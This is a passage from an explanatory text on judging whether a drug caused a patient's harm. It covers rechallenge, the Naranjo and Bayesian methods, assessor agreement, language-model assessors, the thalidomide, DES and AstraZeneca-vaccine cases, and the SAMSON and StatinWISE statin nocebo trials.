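A positive rechallenge is much stronger evidence, because both the first reaction and its return would have to be coincidences. Hammad and colleagues count it among the strongest kinds of evidence in drug safety, provided the diagnosis is sound. But an illness that comes and goes can return by chance on the day the patient takes the drug again.

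Expectation can also produce a false positive. A patient who believes a tablet made her ill may feel itchy after taking another, and a doctor who expects a reaction may see one in an ambiguous rash. *The Diagnostic Elimination Diet and Challenge Protocol* describes how clinicians testing for food intolerance at first hid the test substances only from patients. By the end of 1981, the staff knew the standard sequence so well that they risked misjudging subtle reactions. The next month, they began using a different order for each patient and hiding it from themselves too. Repeating a blinded test several times, as researchers later did with statins, makes coincidence a less likely explanation for the results.

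A rechallenge can be negative even when the drug caused the first reaction. The patient may have developed a tolerance to the drug, or may have taken too little the second time. The drug may also have caused the first reaction only in combination with something else. *Guideline for allergological diagnosis of drug hypersensitivity reactions* mentions viral infections and interactions with other drugs. Ruth's cold and her tablets may have caused the hives together, in which case taking a tablet when she was well would not cause hives. Still, the guideline reports that negative results correctly predicted tolerance more than 95 per cent of the time in allergy studies.

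Girard (1987), in *Conclusiveness of rechallenge in the interpretation of adverse drug reactions*, thought doctors were too quick to treat rechallenge as proof. He distinguished the outcome of a rechallenge from the conclusion about what caused that outcome. If Ruth gets hives after taking another tablet, the hives are the outcome. To conclude that the drug caused them, an assessor has to rule out coincidence, expectation, and the dyes and fillers in the tablet.

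### Why doctors rarely try a rechallenge

A second reaction can be worse than the first, and patients usually have little to gain from finding out whether the drug was the cause. In *Causality assessment of adverse effects*, Po and Kendall mention deaths after patients received penicillin again. The flupirtine study recommends rechallenge only when a patient needs the drug for a serious disease and has no alternative. Most of the rechallenges it found happened when patients took the painkiller again without medical supervision. Of the 14 whose outcome was known, 13 had their symptoms return or get worse.

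*IQ DILI Consensus Opinion* (2025), guidance on liver injury in clinical trials, does not encourage rechallenge either. It warns that the few published cases are biased towards those in which the injury came back. Rechallenge may therefore look more dangerous and more informative in the literature than it usually is.

Positive rechallenges are uncommon in reports. Trime, Lapalus and colleagues (2026), in *Review of spontaneous reports with positive rechallenge*, found them in 325 of 5,940 reports (5.5 per cent) to the Toulouse drug-safety centre. Three of the patients with a positive rechallenge died. *Suspected cutaneous adverse drug reactions reported with traditional medicines* found that skin reactions eased after withdrawal in 52.1 per cent of reports from Asia and came back after reintroduction in only 0.3 per cent.

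Four months later, Ruth is rechallenged by accident when she mistakes a leftover tablet for an ordinary painkiller. By evening she has hives again. This time she does not have a cold, and she cannot have been expecting a reaction because she did not know what she had taken. Her case is now at least "probable". To call it "certain", an assessor would have to consider hives a specific enough disorder and exclude every other explanation, and two careful assessors could easily disagree about that.

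### The Naranjo score

In *A Method for Estimating the Probability of Adverse Drug Reactions*, Naranjo, Busto and colleagues (1981) used ten questions, each worth a fixed number of points, to try to make such judgements more consistent. An unknown answer scores zero. The last column gives Ruth's score after the accidental rechallenge.

| Question | Yes | No | Ruth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Do earlier conclusive reports describe this reaction? | +1 | 0 | 0 |
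| 2. Did it appear after the patient took the drug? | +2 | −1 | +2 |
| 3. Did it improve after the patient stopped the drug or took an antidote? | +1 | 0 | +1 |
| 4. Did it return when the patient took the drug again? | +2 | −1 | +2 |
| 5. Could something else have caused it? | −1 | +2 | −1 |
| 6. Did it return when the patient took a placebo? | −1 | +1 | 0 |
| 7. Did tests find a toxic concentration of the drug? | +1 | 0 | 0 |
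| 8. Did it get worse at a higher dose or better at a lower one? | +1 | 0 | 0 |
| 9. Had the patient reacted similarly to this or a similar drug before? | +1 | 0 | 0 |
| 10. Did objective evidence confirm the reaction? | +1 | 0 | +1 |
| **Total** | | | **5** |

A total of 9 or more means "definite", 5 to 8 "probable", 1 to 4 "possible", and 0 or less "doubtful". Ruth scored 3 before the rechallenge, which made her case "possible", and her score of 5 now makes it "probable". If the assessor decides that the second episode rules out the cold, question 5 gives +2 instead of −1 and her total rises to 8, which is still "probable".

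If earlier reports had established that the drug causes hives, she would get a ninth point and her case would be definite. Giving more credence to a reaction that doctors have seen before is sensible, but it makes the top category harder to reach for the first people harmed by a new drug, however clear their cases are.

The fixed points are crude in other ways. Question 2 gives two points whether the reaction began six days or six months after the first dose. Manjhi and colleagues note that the scale considers one drug at a time and ignores drug interactions. The totals are not probabilities, so a score of 8 does not mean the drug is twice as likely to be responsible as at a score of 4.

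### A Bayesian version

A Bayesian assessment does give a probability. Before considering the details of the case, the assessor estimates the odds that the drug was responsible, ideally from epidemiological data. The assessor then multiplies these odds by a likelihood ratio for each finding, as in the informal reasoning about smoking.

Suppose that among people who get hives while taking Ruth's drug, the drug causes one case for every four that have another cause, so the starting odds that the drug is responsible are 1 to 4. The other figures are also invented.

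| Finding | Chance if the drug was the cause | Chance if something else was | Likelihood ratio | Odds after this finding | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | | | | 1 to 4 | 20% |
| Hives began on day six | 60% | 20% | 3 | 3 to 4 | 43% |
| They cleared within three days of stopping | 80% | 40% | 2 | 3 to 2 | 60% |
| They returned after another tablet | 70% | 7% | 10 | 15 to 1 | 94% |

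The whole calculation is ¼ × 3 × 2 × 10 = 15. Odds of 15 to 1 are a probability of 15/16, or about 94 per cent.

Multiplying the ratios is valid only if the findings are independent once the cause is fixed. If the drug caused the hives, knowing when they began must not change the chance that they would clear quickly or return, and the same must be true if something else caused them. A condition that comes and goes breaks this assumption. If Ruth has had short bouts of hives for years, an assessor who has seen one bout clear quickly should be less surprised by another bout. The assessor might then give the rechallenge a ratio of 4 rather than 10, which would reduce the final odds to 6 to 1, a probability of about 86 per cent.

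The result also depends heavily on the starting odds. If these were 1 to 40, the same three findings would give final odds of only 3 to 2, or a probability of 60 per cent. Assessors therefore need some idea of how often the drug causes the reaction in general before they can judge one patient's case, and for a new drug this may be little more than a guess. *Evaluation of inter-rater agreement between three causality assessment methods used in pharmacovigilance* (2016) describes Bayesian methods as more credible than the alternatives but less popular, because the calculations are complex. However, a Bayesian assessor has to state the assumptions, so someone who disagrees can change a number and see how it affects the result.

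### Whether assessors agree

Studies of agreement usually report *kappa*, which corrects for agreement expected by chance. It is the observed agreement minus the chance agreement, divided by 1 minus the chance agreement. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than expected by chance.

In *A study of agreement between the Naranjo algorithm and WHO-UMC criteria* (Belhekar, Taur and Munshi, 2014), one assessor judged 913 reactions by both methods, and the results matched about 95 per cent of the time. But the assessor had rated 99.2 per cent "possible" on the Naranjo scale and 93.9 per cent under WHO-UMC. Assigning categories at random in those proportions would produce matches about 93 per cent of the time. Kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance, was only 0.143.

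Assessors often disagree about the same case. In 1981, Naranjo and colleagues had two physicians and four pharmacists judge 63 suspected reactions before using their new scale, and kappas ranged from 0.21 to 0.40. In *Inter‐expert agreement of seven criteria in causality assessment of adverse drug reactions* (2007), Arimone, Miremont‐Salamé and colleagues asked five senior experts for the probability that a drug was responsible in each of 31 cases. The kappa was 0.05, hardly better than chance. The experts agreed much more, with a kappa of 0.64, on whether there was direct evidence such as a toxic blood level or a reaction where the drug was applied.

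More explicit rules do not always help. Mouton and colleagues compared WHO-UMC with the Liverpool tool, a flowchart based on Naranjo's questions, using 48 cases and four assessors. For each case, two assessors used one method and two used the other. Kappa was 0.61 for WHO-UMC and 0.27 for the flowchart. All four assessors said that the flowchart had led them to "probable" when they thought a case was definite. The tool's developers had obtained a higher kappa, 0.43, among seven assessors of 37 published cases, according to *Development and Inter-Rater Reliability of the Liverpool Adverse Drug Reaction Causality Assessment*. Mouton's assessors were new to the tool, which may account for some of the difference.

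Methods also disagree with one another. *Causality assessment of adverse drug reactions* (Macedo, Marques and colleagues, 2005) compared several scoring methods with a panel using the WHO approach on 200 reactions and found an average kappa of 0.26. *Comparison of Three Methods (Consensual Expert Judgement), (Algorithmic and Probabilistic Approaches)* (Théophile, Arimone and colleagues, 2010) tested two methods against an expert panel's consensus on 50 cases. The French national algorithm identified 42 per cent of the reactions that the panel attributed to a drug and ruled out a drug in 92 per cent of the others. A probabilistic method identified 96 per cent of the first group and ruled out a drug in 42 per cent of the second, so an agency's choice of method could decide whether it noticed a problem.

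All these studies measure agreement, but experts can agree and be wrong. A placebo-controlled trial offers a rare chance to check their judgments, because the trial drug cannot have caused an event in a patient on placebo. The Applied Clinical Trials study asked four drug-safety experts to judge 50 serious events from three lung cancer trials without knowing which treatment the patients had received. All four agreed in only 32 per cent of cases. Twenty of the events had happened to patients on placebo. The doctors running the trials had judged four of these 20 to be related to the drug, and the four experts judged 1, 4, 5 and 14 of them to be related. They were supposed to call an event related whenever they could not rule the drug out, so some of these errors were deliberate caution, but the experts' counts varied widely even though they had the same instruction.

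### Language models as assessors

Because there are so many reports to read, researchers have begun testing language models as assessors. In *Optimizing Large Language Models for Causality Assessment in Pharmacovigilance*, Heckmann, Vermillet and colleagues (2026) had OpenAI's GPT-5.2 answer the Naranjo questions for FDA reports. On the 723 reports that human assessors had scored, the model chose the same final category 45 per cent of the time. *Biomedical Large Language Models and Prompt Engineering for Causality Assessment* reports 63.3 per cent agreement in an earlier test with a smaller medical model.

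Many of GPT-5.2's errors came from missing information. The human assessors gave no points for timing in 99 per cent of cases, because the reports did not say when treatment had started or stopped. The model often treated the timing as plausible and gave two points. Heckmann and colleagues raised agreement to 72 per cent on 100 reports by adjusting how randomly the model chose its words in each case. But they guided the adjustments by comparing the model's answers with the human ones, which is impossible for a report that no human has assessed.

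Lopez and colleagues divided the work among four AI agents, which searched the literature, checked drug labels, looked for objective evidence and reasoned about the case. The study's junior assessor, who had also drafted the expert scores, then read the agents' reasoning and turned it into points. In a test on 215 reports containing 1,562 pairs of a drug and a suspected reaction, the final categories matched the experts' in 79.4 per cent of pairs, with a kappa of 0.587. Calling every pair "doubtful" would have matched the experts in about 56 per cent.

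Both systems had trouble deciding whether something other than the drug could have caused the reaction, with a kappa of 0.18 for GPT-5.2 and 0.27 for the four agents. The senior experts in the 2007 study also found this hard, with a kappa of 0.12. The reports are part of the problem, because only 16 of the 1,562 pairs earned a point for dechallenge and none earned any for rechallenge. A better model might reason more carefully about such reports, but it could not recover test results that nobody had recorded. Both studies used human judgements as the standard, so neither can show how often the models or the humans were right.

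The Uppsala centre rarely warns of a new hazard on the basis of one report. Its staff use the WHO-UMC categories for single cases and Hill's list when they have several reports of the same reaction, according to UMC's *Clinical assessment*.

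## Thalidomide, DES and a COVID-19 vaccine: harms established from a few cases

A handful of patients can reveal a new hazard. Doctors linked thalidomide to limb defects, the hormone diethylstilbestrol (DES) to a rare cancer, and AstraZeneca's COVID-19 vaccine to a clotting disorder before anyone had run a large study. Later evidence confirmed all three links. The doctors did not know the mechanism in the first two cases and knew only part of it in the third.

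### Thalidomide and limb defects

In May and June 1961 William McBride, an obstetrician in Sydney, delivered three babies with malformations more severe than any he had seen in seven years. The first had no arms, and its hands seemed to grow straight from its shoulders. The second looked almost the same. All three soon died. EDSITEment's *Sixty Years Ago, a Rash of Mysterious Birth Defects* reports that the hospital's superintendent had been mapping the homes of affected mothers and was worried about a cluster near a nuclear reactor. McBride checked his patients' cards and found that all three mothers had had nausea and that he had given each thalidomide, a sedative he also used for morning sickness. The superintendent had the drug removed from the hospital pharmacy that month.

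This was a sensible precaution, but three cases did not establish the cause. All the mothers were McBride's patients, so something else about his practice might have been responsible. Whatever made the mothers sick might also have harmed their babies. A sales manager at Distillers, the company selling the drug, objected that it had been used in other countries for years and that any such harm would have been noticed there. The James Lind Library's *Thalidomide an unanticipated adverse effect* recounts that McBride wrote to *The Lancet* that December, reporting severe malformations in the babies of one in five women who had taken the drug. His letter gave the usual rate of malformations as about 1.5 per cent, but did not include the number of babies used to calculate either figure.

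Widukind Lenz, a paediatrician in Hamburg, had reached the same conclusion independently. According to the James Lind Library, his suspicion began with one affected child's mother, whose hands and feet had tingled and grown weak while she was taking thalidomide. He found that 41 of 46 mothers of babies with the characteristic limb defect had taken the drug in early pregnancy, according to Sydney University Press.

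A mother whose baby is malformed may search her memory harder than other mothers, which would exaggerate the link between the drug and the defects. Understanding Animal Research's *Sixty years on* describes women who made the opposite mistake, thinking they had never taken thalidomide when they had used Grippex, a flu remedy that contained it. The differences between countries did not depend on anyone's memory. West Germany had thousands of affected babies and East Germany had none. Canada had more than 150, while the United States, where the FDA never approved the drug for sale in those years, had almost none.

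Lenz and Knapp (1962) reported in *Die Thalidomid-Embryopathie* that 0.17 per cent of newborns in Hamburg had this malformation, but that other malformations had not become more common there. Better recording would have raised the numbers for other defects too. Thalidomide did its damage when the mother took it between about 20 and 36 days after conception, according to *Age-related changes in patients with upper limb thalidomide embryopathy*. A woman who took it only later in pregnancy could have a healthy baby, so an investigator who counted any use in pregnancy as exposure would have underestimated the danger.

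McBride guessed that thalidomide and the cancer drug aminopterin both interfered with the embryo's use of a nutrient. Both are derivatives of glutamic acid, and doctors knew that aminopterin could end a pregnancy. But in 2010 Takumi Ito and colleagues showed in zebrafish and chicks that thalidomide stunts growing limbs by binding to a protein called cereblon. Thalidomide had harmed about 10,000 children by the time most countries withdrew it in 1961 and 1962, according to *Epidemiological Surveillance of Birth Defects Compatible with Thalidomide Embryopathy in Brazil*.

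### DES and a rare cancer

In the late 1960s doctors in Boston treated several young women, aged 15 to 22, for a type of vaginal cancer that was almost unheard of at that age. One patient's mother wondered whether the cause was DES, a synthetic oestrogen she had taken while pregnant with her daughter. Doctors prescribed it at the time to prevent miscarriage.

Arthur Herbst and colleagues tested her idea in 1971 with a case-control study. For each of eight patients, they chose four controls, girls born in the same hospital within a few days of the patient. Seven of the eight patients' mothers had taken DES, compared with none of the 32 controls' mothers.

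In seven of the eight groups of five, exactly one mother had taken DES, and each time she was the patient's mother. If DES made no difference, the chance that she was the patient's mother would be one in five in each group, and the chance that she was in all seven would be (1/5)⁷, or 1 in 78,125.

Confounding was a more serious worry than chance. Doctors gave DES to women with troubled pregnancies, and the trouble itself might have caused the cancer. Six of the eight patients' mothers had lost an earlier pregnancy, compared with 5 of the 32 control mothers. But, as with smoking, a confounder could explain the whole association only if it was associated with the cancer at least as strongly as DES was. Earlier pregnancy loss had a much weaker association with the cancer.

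*Epidemiological studies of the effects of diethylstilboestrol* (1989) puts an exposed daughter's risk of the cancer at about 1 in 1,000 by the age of 34, and reports that Herbst's group thought some other factor had to be present too. Researchers who followed 1,000 exposed daughters from birth would therefore have expected only about one case after more than thirty years. Herbst and colleagues could work with eight patients because they started with the cancer and looked back for its cause. DES was not the only cause either. A registry later gathered more cases of these cancers and obtained the pregnancy histories of 66 mothers, eight of whom had no record of taking DES or anything like it.

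### Clots after a COVID-19 vaccine

Norway began using AstraZeneca's vaccine in February 2021, mainly for health workers, and suspended it on 11 March. *Thrombosis and Thrombocytopenia after ChAdOx1 nCoV-19 Vaccination* (Schultz et al., 2021) describes five health workers aged 32 to 54 who developed blood clots 7 to 10 days after their first dose. According to NEJM Journal Watch, three of them died, and 132,686 people in Norway had received a dose.

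The Norwegian group later counted six patients, five of whom had clots in the veins that drain the brain, according to *Vaccine Induced Immune Thrombotic Thrombocytopenia*. A Dutch study by Coutinho and colleagues (2012) had found about 28 cases of such clots a year per million women aged 31 to 50, roughly twice the rate for all adults. Even at that higher rate, 132,686 people would have had about 0.3 cases in four weeks, but the Norwegian doctors saw five in two weeks.

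The patients also had very few platelets, the blood cells that help clots to form. Doctors knew this combination of clots and few platelets from a reaction to heparin, a drug that prevents clotting. In some patients, heparin provokes antibodies against the protein platelet factor 4 (PF4), and these antibodies activate the platelets, which form clots and get used up. All five Norwegian patients had high levels of antibodies against PF4, though none had taken heparin. They had no antibodies to a coronavirus protein that an infection would have exposed them to, so an earlier case of COVID-19 was an unlikely explanation.

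*Thrombotic Thrombocytopenia after ChAdOx1 nCov-19 Vaccination* (Greinacher et al., 2021) reports the same illness in 11 patients in Germany and Austria. Their symptoms began 5 to 16 days after vaccination, and six of the patients died. Greinacher's group also tested blood samples from a larger set of suspected cases. All 28 samples that screened positive for the antibodies activated platelets in the laboratory when PF4 was present, without any heparin.

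The antibodies explained how the clots formed and showed that the patients had the same disorder, but laboratory tests could not identify what had provoked the antibodies. The link to the vaccine still rested on the number of cases and their timing. A positive antibody test also did not prove much by itself. *High Prevalence of Anti-PF4 Antibodies Following ChAdOx1 nCov-19 (AZD1222) Vaccination* reports antibodies to PF4 in 29 of 43 vaccinated people who had no clots, though the levels were low and the antibodies had no effect on platelets.

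Researchers took another five years to find the missing step. The vaccine carries its genetic material in a modified adenovirus, a common type of virus. Wang, Schönborn and colleagues (2026), in *Adenoviral Inciting Antigen and Somatic Hypermutation in VITT*, traced the harmful antibodies to an immune response against a protein in the virus's core. A mutation in a few antibody-producing cells redirects the response towards PF4, which resembles part of the viral protein. One such antibody caused clots in 13 of 15 mice. After the researchers reversed the mutation, the antibody caused clots in 3 of 12. Of 100 patients, 99 carried particular variants of an antibody gene. Between 20 and 60 per cent of people have these variants, depending on ethnicity, so most people with them never develop the disorder.

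### Why so few cases were enough

The number of cases expected by coincidence is the number of people exposed, multiplied by the background rate and by the length of the period in which a case would count. Suppose 260,000 people take a new drug, a disease strikes one person in a million each year, and an investigator counts only cases within four weeks of the first dose. The expected number of cases is 260,000 × 1/1,000,000 × 4/52 = 0.02.

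A distinctive injury keeps the background rate low, because investigators can exclude similar illnesses with other causes. If the injury follows soon after exposure, there is less time for a coincidence to occur. Investigators can count the people exposed if there are good records of who took the drug. The cancer caused by DES appeared twenty years after exposure, but it was so unusual in young women that investigators still found the connection.

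If cases occur independently, the number that arise by chance follows a *Poisson distribution*. If 0.02 cases are expected, the probability of three or more is 1 − e^(−0.02) × (1 + 0.02 + 0.02²/2), which is about 1.3 in a million. The second column below is for someone who suspected, before seeing any cases, that this drug caused this disease. The third is for someone who searches 10,000 drug-disease pairs, each with 0.02 cases expected, for any with unusually many cases.

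| Cases seen | Chance for one pair | Chance for at least one of 10,000 pairs |
|---|---|---|
| 1 or more | 2% | almost certain |
| 2 or more | 1 in 5,000 | 86% |
| 3 or more | 1.3 in a million | 1.3% |
| 4 or more | 6.6 in a billion | 1 in 15,000 |

A search of a large database should therefore turn up two cases by chance, even if they look damning to the doctor who sees them. Three are still hard to dismiss after a search of that size. An investigator who finds a cluster by searching can also test the suspicion on new cases from elsewhere, since those cases played no part in raising it.

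The result depends heavily on the background rate. If doctors had been missing nine cases of the disease in ten, the true expected number would be 0.2 rather than 0.02, and the chance of three or more would rise to about 1 in 870. Doctors could easily miss that many cases of a disease they recognise only after being warned to look for it. The calculation also deals only with chance, so Herbst and colleagues could not have used it to determine whether DES or the troubled pregnancies caused the cancers.

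### Reports that can stand alone

Some reports need no such calculation. In *Anecdotes that provide definitive evidence*, Aronson and Hauben (2006) describe four kinds of report that, if well documented, can establish that a drug harmed the patient, even when no one has checked whether the harm stops when the drug is withdrawn or returns when it is given again.

| Kind of report | Example | What the investigator finds |
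|---|---|---|
| Deposit of the drug | A urinary stone | The stone consists mostly of the drug or a product of it |
| Place or pattern of injury | Damage around a vein after chemotherapy | The injury is where the drug leaked out |
| Damage that a test can confirm | A rash in sunlight | Skin reacts to the drug and ultraviolet light together |
| Infection | Sepsis after treatment with live bacteria | The microbe in the patient matches the one in the product |

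The causal claims about deposits and infections depend on seeing part of the mechanism, because the investigator finds the drug or microbe inside the injury. Even then, it may not have caused the injury. A kidney stone that contains only a little of the diuretic triamterene may have formed for other reasons and picked up the drug afterwards.

An injury's location is less direct evidence. It is persuasive because doctors already know that certain drugs damage tissue on contact, but they can attribute an injury to an injection without knowing exactly how it happened. In Nicolau's syndrome, skin dies around the site of an injection. The injection is clearly responsible, although nobody has worked out how much the needle, the volume of fluid and the drug each contribute.

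The sunlight test depends mainly on comparison. A doctor puts the drug on some patches of skin and the same preparation without the drug on others, then shines ultraviolet light on some patches of each kind. A reaction only where the skin had both the drug and the light is evidence that the combination caused it, whatever the chemistry. The test is in effect a small, controlled rechallenge, and it can still miss a real allergy.

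The reports on thalidomide and DES would not have qualified as definitive. Nobody found thalidomide in a malformed limb, and DES had left the daughters' bodies long before their cancers appeared. The vaccine reports came closer, since doctors could show the antibodies' effect on platelets, but in 2021 they could not trace the antibodies to the vaccine. For all three products, investigators had to compare the number of patients with the number they would have expected. Aronson and Hauben add that even a definitive report cannot show how often a drug causes the harm, which takes a larger study.

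### Dx3: the drug, the patient and the two together

Anjum, Chandler and Rocca (2022), in *Dispositions and Causality Assessment in Pharmacovigilance*, propose a method called Dx3 for small sets of reports. It relies on *dispositions*, which are properties that show only in the right circumstances. A glass is fragile, for example, even if nobody ever drops it. The assessor asks whether the drug has a disposition to cause the event, whether the patient was already prone to it, and whether the drug and this patient together could have produced it. For each question, the assessor rates the evidence as strong, good or moderate and explains why. The method has no overall score and doesn't require the assessor to choose a category such as "probable".

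One of Anjum and colleagues' examples, with partly invented details, is an elderly leukaemia patient who developed an inflamed gallbladder while taking the cancer drug nilotinib. The inflammation cleared when the patient stopped the drug and came back both times the patient restarted it. Very ill people are prone to this condition anyway, and Anjum and colleagues argue that this rival explanation would keep the case at "possible" under the WHO-UMC system. In Dx3, the patient's poor health counts as good evidence of vulnerability, but the two recurrences after restarting the drug are strong evidence that it set off the illness. Animal studies had also found damage to the liver and bile ducts. They therefore consider the case against nilotinib strong.

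Their other example shows that a patient's vulnerability can be part of how a drug causes harm, rather than a competing explanation. A 13-year-old boy fell into a coma a few hours after a single dose of the antiparasitic drug ivermectin and recovered within two days. Anjum and colleagues assumed he had been healthy and found only moderate evidence that he was vulnerable. But the original report, by Baudou and colleagues (2020), had identified mutations in his ABCB1 gene, which normally helps keep ivermectin out of the brain.

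The method's ranking of evidence is harder to defend. It counts a plausible mechanism in the scientific literature as strong evidence about the drug, but a correlation that suggests causation as only good evidence. Plausible mechanisms are easy to think of, especially after a harm has appeared. In 1961 an assessor using the method could have rated McBride's comparison with aminopterin above Lenz's figure of 41 mothers out of 46, though Lenz's figures were much better evidence and McBride's chemical theory led nowhere.

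*Severe Gastrointestinal Toxicity Following the Use of Gilteritinib* describes how doctors in Catania applied Dx3 to patients who had severe gut problems after taking a leukaemia drug. Anjum and colleagues offered no test of whether different assessors reach the same ratings, and said the realistic aim was a common language for disagreement rather than consensus. This aim is reasonable because experts often disagree when they use the older methods, but a regulator must still decide what to do when assessors disagree.

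### How often such alarms are right

Thalidomide, DES and the vaccine are famous partly because the doctors who suspected harm were right. To find out how typical this was, G. R. Venning re-examined 47 anecdotal reports published in four leading medical journals in 1963 (*Validity of anecdotal reports of suspected adverse drug reactions*, 1982). He judged 35 of them, about three-quarters, clearly correct.

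*Case reports of suspected adverse drug reactions* (Loke, Price and colleagues, 2006), a later and less encouraging survey, looked for follow-up research on 63 suspected reactions that journals had published in 1997. It found no further detailed evaluation for 52, and controlled studies supported only three. Most of the other reports had not been checked, so the lack of support does not show that they were false.

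Regulators and companies often act on such reports anyway. Onakpoya, Heneghan and Aronson (2016) studied 462 medicines withdrawn between 1953 and 2013 because of adverse reactions, and found that the evidence for 72 per cent of the withdrawals consisted of anecdotal reports. Some of those withdrawals may have been mistakes, but few people will run the studies that could show this once a drug is off the market.

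One false alarm was checked thoroughly. In 1998 Andrew Wakefield and colleagues described 12 children with bowel and developmental disorders in *The Lancet*. The parents of eight linked the start of their child's symptoms to the measles, mumps and rubella (MMR) vaccine. The journal retracted the paper in 2010, citing false statements about how the children had been referred and about ethical approval.

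Even an honest report of these 12 children would have been weak evidence. Autism is far more common than the cancers Herbst studied, most British children had the vaccine, and parents often notice the first signs at around the age when children receive it. Suppose that 600,000 children have the vaccine in a year, that one in a thousand is autistic, and that their parents first notice signs at times spread evenly over the following twelve months. About 23 families would then notice the first signs within two weeks of the injection by coincidence. Madsen and colleagues (2002) compared vaccinated with unvaccinated children, which the case reports had not done, using records of 537,303 Danish children. The vaccinated children had 0.92 times the unvaccinated children's risk of autism, a difference that chance could easily produce.

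## Statins, vaccines and phone calls: comparing people with themselves

Eight patients were enough to implicate DES because their cancer was almost unheard of in young women. Muscle pain is harder to investigate, since many older people have it whether or not they take any medicine. Statins, which lower cholesterol, have a reputation for causing muscle pain. Most people who start a statin later stop taking it, and side effects are the most common reason.

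Patients' experience seems to conflict with the results of blinded trials. *Why Do I Get Side Effects?* (Howard, Wood and Francis, 2022) cites studies in which up to 10 to 15 per cent of patients who knew they were taking a statin had muscle pain. But in blinded trials with more than 80,000 patients, those on placebo stopped taking their tablets because of side effects more often than those on statins. These averages over thousands of other people don't help a patient whose legs ache badly, because that patient might be an exception.

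An *N-of-1 trial* is a randomised experiment on one patient. The patient takes the drug in some periods and a placebo in others, in random order, and neither the patient nor the doctors know which is which until the end. Doctors sometimes try a rechallenge after a suspected drug reaction, and an N-of-1 trial is a planned, blinded and repeated version of that. Because the order is random, a bad month is as likely to fall in a placebo period as in a drug period, so the placebo periods give a fair estimate of how the patient would have felt without the drug.

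### The SAMSON trial

*Side Effect Patterns in a Crossover Trial* (Howard, Wood and colleagues, 2021) reports SAMSON (Self-Assessment Method for Statin Side-effects Or Nocebo), a set of N-of-1 trials on 60 people. All had given up statins because of intolerable symptoms that began within two weeks of starting them. Each received 12 bottles, one for each month of the year. Four contained a statin (20 mg of atorvastatin a day), four contained identical placebo tablets and four were empty. The patients used a phone app to score their symptoms every day from 0 (none) to 100 (the worst imaginable). They could stop a month's tablets early if the symptoms became intolerable. Of the 60 patients, 49 completed the year.

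The average symptom score was 8.0 in the months without tablets, 15.4 in the placebo months and 16.3 in the statin months. Taking either kind of tablet roughly doubled the patients' symptoms. The difference of 0.9 between statin and placebo could have been due to chance.

Harm that comes from expecting a treatment to be harmful is called a *nocebo effect*, a term that dates from 1961 according to *Statin-related Muscle Toxicity*. Howard and colleagues measured it with a *nocebo ratio*:

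nocebo ratio = (placebo score − no-tablet score) / (statin score − no-tablet score)

Dividing the rounded averages, 7.4 by 8.3, gives about 0.89, and the researchers reported 0.90. Placebo tablets therefore produced about 90 per cent of the extra symptoms that statin tablets did. This does not mean that 90 per cent of the patients were wrong about statins, or that expectation caused 90 per cent of each patient's pain.

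The researchers planned to calculate a ratio for each patient and then average the ratios. This failed because some patients felt hardly any worse on statins than on no tablets, and some felt better. For example, a patient with scores of 10 on no tablets, 14 on placebo and 10.1 on statins would have a ratio of 40. The average ratio was 2.2, with a margin of error from −62 to 67. On a statistician's advice, the researchers instead averaged the scores first, then calculated one ratio from those averages. Changing a planned analysis is often a reason for suspicion, but readers can ignore the ratio and look at the three average scores.

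Symptoms on placebo could be severe. Patients stopped early in 38 of 221 placebo months (17 per cent) because they could not tolerate the symptoms, compared with 46 of 213 statin months (22 per cent). One patient withdrew from the trial after a placebo month in which the symptoms kept getting worse.

### Why stopping and restarting had misled the patients

Many of the SAMSON patients had tried several statins or doses before the trial, so they had already been through dechallenge and rechallenge. Their observations were probably accurate, since symptoms in the trial also came on after patients started tablets and eased soon after they stopped. Within three days of stopping, symptom scores had fallen by more than half on 50 per cent of occasions with statins and 60 per cent with placebo. How much symptoms rose or eased did not help to distinguish a statin from a placebo.

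The patients had therefore been right that taking the tablets made them ill, but mostly wrong about why. When a patient stops taking a statin, she removes both the atorvastatin and her expectation that the tablet will hurt her, and restarting brings both back. An unblinded rechallenge cannot separate their effects, however often she repeats it, but a comparison with a placebo can. Howard and colleagues stress that nocebo symptoms are real, and compare them to the sweating and palpitations of someone threatened by an armed robber.

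Even without a nocebo effect, patients can wrongly blame a drug because of when they stop and restart it. Aches come and go, and people tend to stop a drug when they feel worst and try it again when they feel well. Symptoms will probably ease after an unusually bad spell and get worse after an unusually good one, whatever the patient does. Statisticians call this *regression to the mean*. It can make both dechallenge and rechallenge seem to show that a harmless drug causes the symptoms. Fixing the schedule in advance prevents this error, because the drug no longer starts and stops according to how the patient feels.

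The daily scores showed several of these errors among six patients who had blamed statins before the trial. Two had strong symptoms all year, with or without tablets. Two others had hardly any, although they had previously stopped taking statins because they found them intolerable. The remaining two got worse whenever they took tablets, but about equally on statins and placebo.

### StatinWISE and the evidence from larger trials

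*Statin treatment and muscle symptoms* (Herrett, Williamson and colleagues, 2021) reports a similar set of N-of-1 trials called StatinWISE. The researchers recruited 200 general practice patients who had stopped taking statins, or were thinking of stopping, because of muscle symptoms.

| | SAMSON | StatinWISE |
|---|---|---|
| Patients | 60 | 200 |
| Periods for each patient | 4 statin, 4 placebo, 4 without tablets | 3 statin, 3 placebo |
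| Length of a period | One month | Two months |
| Symptoms scored | Any, from 0 to 100 | Muscle symptoms, from 0 to 10 |
| When patients scored them | Every day | Every day in the last week of a period |
| Average score on statin | 16.3 | 1.68 |
| Average score on placebo | 15.4 | 1.85 |
| Average score without tablets | 8.0 | Not measured |

In StatinWISE, 151 patients scored their symptoms for at least one statin period and one placebo period. Their symptoms were slightly milder on the statin, by an estimated 0.11 points. The 95 per cent confidence interval, the range of true values reasonably compatible with the data, ran from 0.36 points milder to 0.14 points worse. Of the 200 patients in the trial, 86 did not complete it. Intolerable muscle symptoms led 18 to withdraw during a statin period and 13 during a placebo period, too few to show whether the statin affected withdrawals.

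SAMSON gives stronger evidence for a nocebo effect than StatinWISE because it included periods without tablets. StatinWISE had none, so it could not show whether the placebo caused symptoms or patients would have had the same aches anyway.

Statins do sometimes cause muscle pain. *Effect of statin therapy on muscle symptoms* (Reith, Baigent and colleagues, 2022) combined 19 blinded trials with 123,940 participants. In the first year, people on statins reported muscle pain or weakness 7 per cent more often than people on placebo, or about 11 extra reports per 1,000 people. The statin therefore caused about one in 15 of the statin users' reports (0.07 divided by 1.07). After the first year there was no significant excess. SAMSON and StatinWISE were too small to detect an effect of this size, so their results do not conflict with it.

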